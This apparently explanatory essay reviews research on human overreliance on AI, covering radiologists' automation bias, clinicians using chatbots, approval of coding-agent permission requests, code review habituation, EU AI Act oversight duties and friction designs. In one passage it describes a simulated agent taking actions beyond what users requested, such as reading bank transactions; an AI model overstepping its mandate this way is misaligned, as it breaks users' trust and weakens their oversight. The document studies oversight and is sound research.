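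*SpanUQ* also warns that readers may reasonably assume the unhighlighted part of an answer has been checked. The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some evidence against this. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people answered correctly 33% of the time, whether they never saw hedges or saw impersonal ones on other answers. Those who saw first-person hedges on other answers were correct 44% of the time. Hedging some answers didn't seem to make people less careful about the rest. But half of the answers had hedges, and people judged each answer separately. A long report with a few passages highlighted in red might give a stronger impression that someone had checked everything else.

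Clearer labels could reduce the confusion. In Li and Aral's experiment, orange covered both claims with conflicting evidence and claims for which no evidence was found, which call for different responses. An interface could distinguish both from claims that the software never compared with a source. If the museum's opening year were labeled "not compared with a source", the reader would at least know that nobody had verified 1987.

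## What happens when checking is the reviewer's job

Search users usually aren't accountable to anyone if they skip a check. A radiologist or programmer who reviews an AI's work is trained to find its mistakes and may be held responsible for any that get through. If people relied too much on AI mainly because they lacked knowledge or motivation, professional reviewers should mostly avoid doing so.

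### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. What the radiologists believed to be an AI suggested a category each time. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

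| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

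These figures compare scores with right suggestions to scores with wrong ones, not to unaided scores, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions raising scores. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that the AI was simulated and cautions against applying the numbers directly to practice.

A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time when working alone, but only 23% of the time when they could see the AI's mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

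Long experience may therefore give full protection on some tasks, although each group produced only 30 of these readings. The result also covers only false alarms, which a reader can inspect and dismiss. Readers have no mark to check when the AI misses an aneurysm.

AI output can also reassure reviewers without prompting them to look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised a reading after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing the category varied, and sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

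### Where clinicians look

Eye tracking can show whether clinicians still examine the whole image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested a commercial AI system with 12 breast screening radiologists and 150 examinations, half of which showed cancer. With the AI, the chance that the radiologists would rate a random examination with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without it rose from 93% to 97%.

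Reading time barely changed, but the radiologists' fixations covered less of the breast with the AI (9.5%) than without it (11.1%), and the time they spent on the cancer itself rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true if the AI has marked the right place. But a cancer that the AI missed would lie in the area that radiologists now search less, and the averages don't show how often that happened.

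AI marks on an image don't always narrow a reviewer's search. In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), radiologists read chest X-rays on which software had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. With the boxes, they found the abnormality sooner but took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

Neither study focused on wrong advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open an evidence card listing where on the X-ray to look and what signs to look for.

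Participants looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often when the advice was wrong, so many probably noticed something didn't fit. They did this 6.0 times per wrong answer without the card and 8.5 times with it. They still accepted 49% of the wrong advice without the card and 44% with it. Han and colleagues don't treat that small difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

The researchers also recorded whether participants zoomed in on the X-ray or opened the card. Their percentages imply the following rates of rejecting wrong advice:

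| | Zoomed in or opened the card | Did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Card unavailable | 60% | 47% |
| Card available | 67% | 50% |

Some participants may have zoomed in because they already doubted the advice, so the table probably overstates how much zooming in helped. Participants who zoomed in still accepted at least a third of the wrong advice. Some of that advice may not have been wrong, because the researchers took the correct answers from labels in a public dataset rather than from a new diagnosis.

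### Doctors who consult a chatbot

Advice in prose is closer to what search users see. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors given advice with planted errors scored significantly lower.

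Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, reports that scores averaged 73.3% with the errors and 84.9% without them, and that the errors affected three of the six cases. If the whole gap came from those three cases, and only from doctors who consulted ChatGPT, those doctors lost about 33 points on each affected case (11.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7)). The course did not stop the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

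Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. But this comparison doesn't test how doctors respond to errors. If the chatbot's assessments usually matched the doctors' own, the notes would be similar whether or not doctors copied them.

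### What a 97% approval rate means

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, for example by editing files or running commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask permission before each action, so the user can have hundreds of small decisions to review.

Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate can't establish this by itself, because it also depends on how many requests are bad. Let b be the share of requests that the user should refuse, m the share of those that the user approves anyway, and r the share of good requests that the user refuses. Then:

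**approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − r) + b × m**

Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if only one's trust is justified. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses only those and approves 97%. If 1% are bad, a reviewer who approves every bad request and refuses 3% of the good ones also approves about 97% (0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01).

To test whether reviewers catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

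This is much better evidence of habit than the 97%, though it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click from the start. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

Reading every request can be worthwhile even if very few are dangerous. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and five seconds of reading always reveals the danger. By the cost-benefit inequality, reading every request is worthwhile if an accident would be worse than losing 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, of the reviewer's time. Losing a scratch file would be less serious than that, while losing a company's database would be far worse.

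Some programmers say they adjust their attention in this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. But only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 21% said they approve by default and 34% said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

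### The wording, number and grouping of requests

Users can't judge a request they don't understand. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, with little explanation of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

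The same paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval had given the user too little information. Every report describes a failure, so the reports can't show how often a clearer request would have prevented one.

Grouping actions into a plan may help users check them. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, which people may find easier to judge than a command. But users might also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how many more dangers they catch.

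*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing users fewer requests did not help. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused each action. For another, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the rest. The remaining participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

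| | Every action | Model filters requests | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In the group with the model, seven of the ten requests were excessive, yet people still approved nearly half of the excessive ones. They didn't know how many excessive requests to expect, and the higher proportion did not make them more suspicious.

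People who set standing rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, then approved most of the agent's requests. The comparison is not quite fair to this group, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. But of all excessive actions, 60% still went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people reviewed each action. Yan also recruited some extra participants for the standing-rules group only, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

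Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have wanted. Excluding that action, the approval rates are 32% for people who decided on every action and 61% for those with standing rules, so the airport call doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

### Experience with AI agents and AI-written code

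As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the same study, puts the figure above 40% for people who have used it at least 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users.

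In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a text reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic suggests that users come to trust the agent, and that some are just changing a strict default to suit themselves. Judging by the interruptions, experienced users may still supervise the agent by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. These figures don't measure how many errors users catch.

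Code review leaves a more detailed record. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a developer or an AI agent proposes a change in a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for revisions. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, mostly in 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from earliest to latest:

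| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pull requests did not get shorter over this period. People also did not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. That argument is weak, because a careful reviewer would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved. The agents did receive updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the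 two effects are hard to separate.

Other studies of AI-written code also leave it unclear whether reviewers are acting out of habit or justified trust. Salerno and colleagues cite one in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster and received fewer comments than those written only by people. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. To find out, researchers could plant known bugs in pull requests at different points in a reviewer's experience and count how many the reviewer finds.

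### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems, and it names automation bias as a risk. The EU AI Act sets the strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page that carries the amended text, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interfaces. The people in charge must be able to:

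- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

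These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Medical devices are in the later group, according to Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus*, so AI that reads mammograms will generally have until 2028.

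The trial in Pakistan suggests that making reviewers aware of automation bias may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law pays too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias. The general duty to provide suitable interfaces could help, but Article 14 doesn't prescribe a layout or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could warn radiologists about automation bias and still place the AI's suggestion where they see it before the image.

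### Which findings apply to search users

Article 14 would not normally cover an AI Overview, since general web search is not a listed high-risk use. The findings on expertise are more relevant to searchers. Expertise helps when reviewers can judge the answer from what they already know or can see. On the museum question, a Marley fan who remembers the opening is in a similar position to the very experienced radiologist. Someone who knows nothing about Marley is a beginner on this question, even if they are a radiologist.

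The radiologists' error rates don't apply directly to search. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them and had to record a judgment, while a searcher can leave without deciding anything and may need to open several pages, which makes checking more work. On the other hand, the AI in the experiments was wrong far more often than the 9% that Oumi measured for AI Overviews, and factual questions are often easier than reading a scan.

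The decline in attention over repeated permission requests may not carry over to AI Overviews either, because AI Overviews don't require approval. People have to click on a permission request before they can continue, so they have a reason to get rid of it quickly.

Searchers could still become less careful as they get used to AI answers, and they may have less chance than programmers to correct misplaced trust. A programmer who approves bad code may see the program crash, but someone who wrongly believes the museum opened in 1987 may never find out.

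These experiments don't show whether accountability would make searchers more careful, because none compared people who would have to answer for a mistake with people who wouldn't. Han and colleagues told half their participants that a wrong judgment could delay a patient's care, but did not ask whether this made the task feel riskier. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% of practitioners said they are more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. That may be because they are accountable for mistakes at work, but an employer's systems also usually hold more that an agent could damage.

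## Designs that prompt checking and what they cost

Professional reviewers accept a lot of wrong advice even when checking is their job, so reminding search users to be careful probably won't achieve much. An interface can instead change what people do before they accept an answer. If a chatbot is about to give 1987 as the Marley museum's opening year, it could:

- ask the reader to guess the year first
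- hide the answer until the reader asks for it
- make the reader wait
- reply with a question, such as whether the reader has seen another date
- interrupt only when an error seems likely or would be costly

Friction is effort or delay that designers add on purpose. A cognitive forcing function is friction meant to interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think. Researchers borrowed the idea from fields such as medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

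### Three forcing functions

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the photographs. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing functions were:

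- **On demand:** people clicked a button to see the suggestion.
- **Update:** people chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- **Wait:** people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The table shows how people did at picking out the ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
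| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed a wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With forcing functions, people were more than three times as likely to be correct when the AI was wrong. They still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best.

Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people also rejected more right suggestions. With suggestions shown immediately, the table implies that people were correct about 72% of the time when the AI was right ((0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75). The same calculation gives 67% for forcing functions. If the AI is right with probability p, forcing functions therefore change the share of correct choices by roughly:

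**0.19(1 − p) − 0.05p**

Friction improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is very uncertain because the 5-point loss could be due to chance, but it shows how friction could lower accuracy when an AI is usually right.

People rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower with the forcing functions, but these differences were not significant.

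### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

Having users record a judgment before they see the AI's answer is meant to keep that answer from anchoring them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's advice alongside the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the advice and could revise their diagnosis.

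| | Advice shown immediately | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree most.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down. But those who diagnosed first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI. They may have anchored on their own judgment instead of the AI's. Changing so few diagnoses has a downside too, because the AI was right about 94% of all findings and the radiologists about 90%. With so few radiologists, the small differences in accuracy are uncertain.

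Doctors working with a language model were more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing its advice and 82% afterwards. The final scores did not differ significantly, although doctors who saw the AI's advice first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Almost everyone in both groups enjoyed using the system, so answering first doesn't have to make people dislike an AI.

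Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant. The trial had no planted errors and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so there was little overreliance for the extra step to prevent.

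The AI also seemed to anchor on the doctors' diagnoses. Its diagnoses included all three of a doctor's initial ones in 48% of sampled cases when it was given them, compared with 3% when it wasn't, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. A chatbot that asks the museum reader for a guess might likewise repeat that guess as its answer. To avoid this, the interface could withhold the guess from the model until it has answered.

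Time matters as well. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision. The score depended mainly on how many valid arguments the essay contained:

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes for the task | 30 minutes for the task |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
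| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People with only ten minutes did worst when they had to wait for the chatbot. With 30 minutes, working alone first seemed to help, although the differences between individual groups weren't significant. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes were worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, with 34% correct compared with 44% for those without it.

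These tasks gave people something to reason from before they saw the AI's answer. Someone who looks up the museum's opening year usually doesn't know it, so a guess would give them little to compare with the answer. Making a judgment first is more useful for a Marley fan or someone who has already read a few sources.

### Delays and answers on request

Hiding an answer behind a button lets people think first, but they may click it straight away. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found experimentally that access to optional AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy led them to seek and follow the advice less often, and they were right more often.

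Making an AI model's help harder to get can reduce reliance without improving decisions. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested designs such as an extra button with a reminder of the user's own expertise. On topics with this friction, people asked for the model's help less often, but their accuracy hardly changed.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) measured the drawbacks of six chatbot designs that add friction. They had 24 people write short paragraphs without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, and with each of the six designs. One design showed the chatbot's reply for only 15 seconds at a time, and another showed it only while the user held down four keys.

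People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. Every kind of friction made them slower, and on average they took longer with friction than when writing without AI. The largest increase, 3.41 minutes, came from a design that required prompts of at least 20 words and limited replies to about half the prompt's length. One person got around it by adding strings of repeated letters to the prompt.

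All six designs increased frustration. One participant said the disappearing replies left them working out "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. Most designs did help people remember what they had written, but Chen and Gero planted no errors, so their study is better evidence of the drawbacks of friction than of whether it improves checking.

### Questions in place of verdicts

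A chatbot can ask a question that helps the reader judge a claim, such as "Does the source give the date of the opening or of a later visit?" *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which questions designed to prompt reasoning made people better at spotting flawed claims. Such questions differ from the clarifying questions that chatbots ask to find out what a user wants.

One of Chen and Gero's designs only asked questions. It roughly doubled the time people spent, but also raised the share of their text they could recall from 38% to 78%. Some people found the questions useful, but one who already knew what to argue wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts". Someone who just wants a museum's opening date would probably have even less patience for questions.

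A milder approach gives the reasoning but lets the reader draw the conclusion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested this design, a disclaimer, and highlighting of uncertain words, using logic questions and estimates from images. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, all three reduced overreliance in some settings but generally didn't help the 400 participants tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly rejecting it.

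In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, and three of the plans contained an error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no questions.

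People who considered the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only compared with the "what if" group, not with people who got no questions.

An adjusted analysis, however, found that asking people about the assumptions lowered the odds of an accurate judgment by 55% compared with asking no questions. It exactly reversed the ranking of the four groups, and it also reversed which tasks people judged more accurately. This may be because the researchers coded accurate judgments as inaccurate in the model. If so, the adjusted result would favour the questions about assumptions.

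### Errors caught per check

A prompt that makes people check more answers isn't necessarily a good one, because most of those answers may be right. Two measures show how well a design directs checking:

**errors caught per check = errors caught ÷ number of checks**

**checking gap = share of wrong answers checked − share of right answers checked**

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and every check is accurate. Design A prompts checks on 40% of answers, regardless of whether they are wrong. Design B prompts checks on 6 wrong answers and 9 right ones.

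| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers checked | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Right answers checked | 36 of 90 (40%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Errors caught per check | 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10 | 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40 |
| Checking gap | 0 points | 50 points |
| Total time at 60 seconds per check | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Errors missed | 6 | 4 |

Design B catches more errors in less than half the time. Design A does no better per check than choosing answers at random.

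Neither measure is enough by itself. A design that prompts only one check, on a wrong answer, scores a perfect 1.0 for errors caught per check but misses the other nine errors. A design that prompts checks on all 10 wrong answers and half of the right ones has the same 50-point gap as Design B, but takes 55 checks.

The best design also depends on how much time a mistake wastes. After using Design B, a reader could find the last four errors by checking the other 85 answers, which would take 85 minutes, or about 21 minutes per error. That would be worthwhile for the guidebook writer, who loses two hours to each mistake, but not for the casual reader, who loses ten minutes.

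Real checks often miss errors. If a check finds only 17% of errors, as the experiment with the AI called Theta suggested, Design B catches about one error instead of six. A check can also falsely reassure people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians rated whether the sources an AI cited supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they resisted 35% of wrong recommendations and adopted 77% of correct ones, compared with 92% and 34% when they thought none did.

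### Prompting only when the risk is high

Design B needs a way to tell which answers to check. It could use the AI's uncertainty, but that has the same problems as coloured confidence cues. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) proposes using people's behaviour instead. For example, if someone keeps copying an AI's text into a document, the software could highlight the names and numbers they paste. This would prompt them at a useful moment, just before a wrong date ends up in a guidebook. But copying was only associated with overreliance, and someone might paste text into a document to check it.

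Another signal is how much the user trusts the AI. In an experiment from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave arguments for its answer when people's trust was low and arguments for a different answer when their trust was high. Among people with low trust, underreliance fell from 65% to 44%. Adjusting to the user can therefore address needless doubt as well as overreliance. A search engine would have to ask people how much they trust it or infer this from their behaviour, and either method could be inaccurate.

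*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for friction at critical decision points, but a search engine can't always identify those points from the question. A question about a drug dose is recognisably high-stakes, while one about the Marley museum could come from someone settling an argument or writing a guidebook. The search engine could let readers mark an answer as important and run more thorough checks on the answers they mark.

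Adding friction to some answers can also change how people use the answers without it. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, adding friction on some topics markedly changed how often people asked for help on others. A test of selective prompts should therefore also measure how often people check the answers that have no prompt.

### Who benefits and how long effects last

Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that such designs may mostly help people who already like to think hard.

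The gap was much smaller for noticing which ingredient was the problem. The rate of noticing rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Forcing functions may therefore help most people notice an error, though fewer go on to work out the best answer.

These experiments lasted one or two sessions, so they don't show whether people would keep checking after months of prompts. Related research suggests that people can retain a correction without becoming better at judging new claims:

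- *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a study in which an AI dialogue corrected misconceptions about psychology. People who had it still did better two months later than people who had a neutral conversation.
- *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced false beliefs but didn't build a lasting ability to spot misinformation.

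Having the AI ask questions might do more to form a habit. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) tested an AI that asked people questions to help them interpret a character for acting, and left the writing to them. After the AI was gone, they rated their tendency to recall its questions or ask themselves similar ones at 4.87 out of 7. The rating is self-reported, and the questions were about acting, not whether claims were true.

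People may also become less capable when AI answers come without friction. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had received complete answers from an AI did worse when they had to work alone. The researchers tested them immediately, so the effect might disappear within hours.

### The case against friction

The most obvious drawback is time. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 answers takes 50 minutes, longer than all 40 checks under Design A, and the reader may not have checked anything. Selective prompts reduce this delay, but only if the software has a good way to tell which answers are risky.

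People may also get used to prompts, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do with permission requests. Fewer prompts might keep people alert, but in Yan's experiment, filtering out harmless requests didn't make people more suspicious of the rest. A prompt that shows conflicting evidence, such as a source with the date 1986 next to an answer of 1987, may be harder to dismiss automatically than another "Are you sure?"

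Prompts to check can also make readers doubt correct answers. If 5% of checks on correct answers lead readers to reject them, Design A causes about 2 such mistakes per 100 answers and Design B about 0.5.

Users may avoid a product that slows them down. The veterinary radiologists who had to diagnose first rated their willingness to use the AI at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the others, though the difference wasn't significant. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding AI Overviews didn't make people less satisfied, and the doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's advice enjoyed using it. How much extra effort people accept seems to depend on what they're doing at the time.

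When a company adds friction to its product, it can quickly see if users leave or ask fewer questions, but it usually can't see that someone avoided repeating a wrong date. A competitor can also attract impatient users by answering immediately. Companies that sell to hospitals or law firms have more reason to add checks, because their customers may be liable for mistakes.

Prompts to check an answer would not annoy most users if they were off by default, but the people who turned them on might mainly be those who already check answers carefully. A company could instead turn the prompts on by default for medical or legal questions and let users switch them off.

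### More accurate answers and automated checks

Improving the answers helps even people who never check. If the number of wrong answers in the example falls from 10 to 5, a reader who checks nothing accepts five errors and spends no extra time. With the original answers, a reader using Design B accepts four errors and spends 15 minutes.

Prompts also become less efficient as AI answers become more accurate. If Design B still prompts checks on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, errors caught per check fall from 0.40 when ten answers in 100 are wrong to 0.24 when five are, and to about 0.06 when only one is. The case for adding friction to every answer weakens as AI improves, but prompts for high-stakes questions may remain worthwhile.

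Automated checks could find errors before the reader sees them. Software could compare the museum's opening year with several sources and correct it, or report that they disagree. It could also highlight contradictions within an answer, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests.

People can also rely too much on an automated checker. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, they overrelied on AI explanations that indicated whether a document supported an answer. This problem could be worse for long answers. When a tool retrieved relevant passages instead, people judged the answers about as well as they did with the full document, and they worked faster. It may therefore be better to automate retrieving the evidence than giving a verdict, at least when a person will make the final decision.

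Automated checkers can also accept bad information. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave AI agents corrupted results from three kinds of tools. Even when instructed to verify conflicting results, the six models tested adopted an average of 30% to 70% of the corrupted results, depending on the tool. The instructions reduced errors, but a system that checks its answers with unreliable tools can still repeat the tools' mistakes.

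When sources disagree, software could show the reader both answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined a similar design, in which people saw an AI's two most likely answers. This helped when it made the right answer easy to verify, but people sometimes seemed to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second. If a museum answer listed 1987 before 1986, readers might anchor on 1987 in the same way.

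Even with good automated checks, people still have some work to do. In the same study, people often noticed malicious intentions that the AI had missed in examples of deceptive behaviour. Software can find that sources disagree about when the museum opened, but the reader knows best whether the date matters enough to contact the museum.
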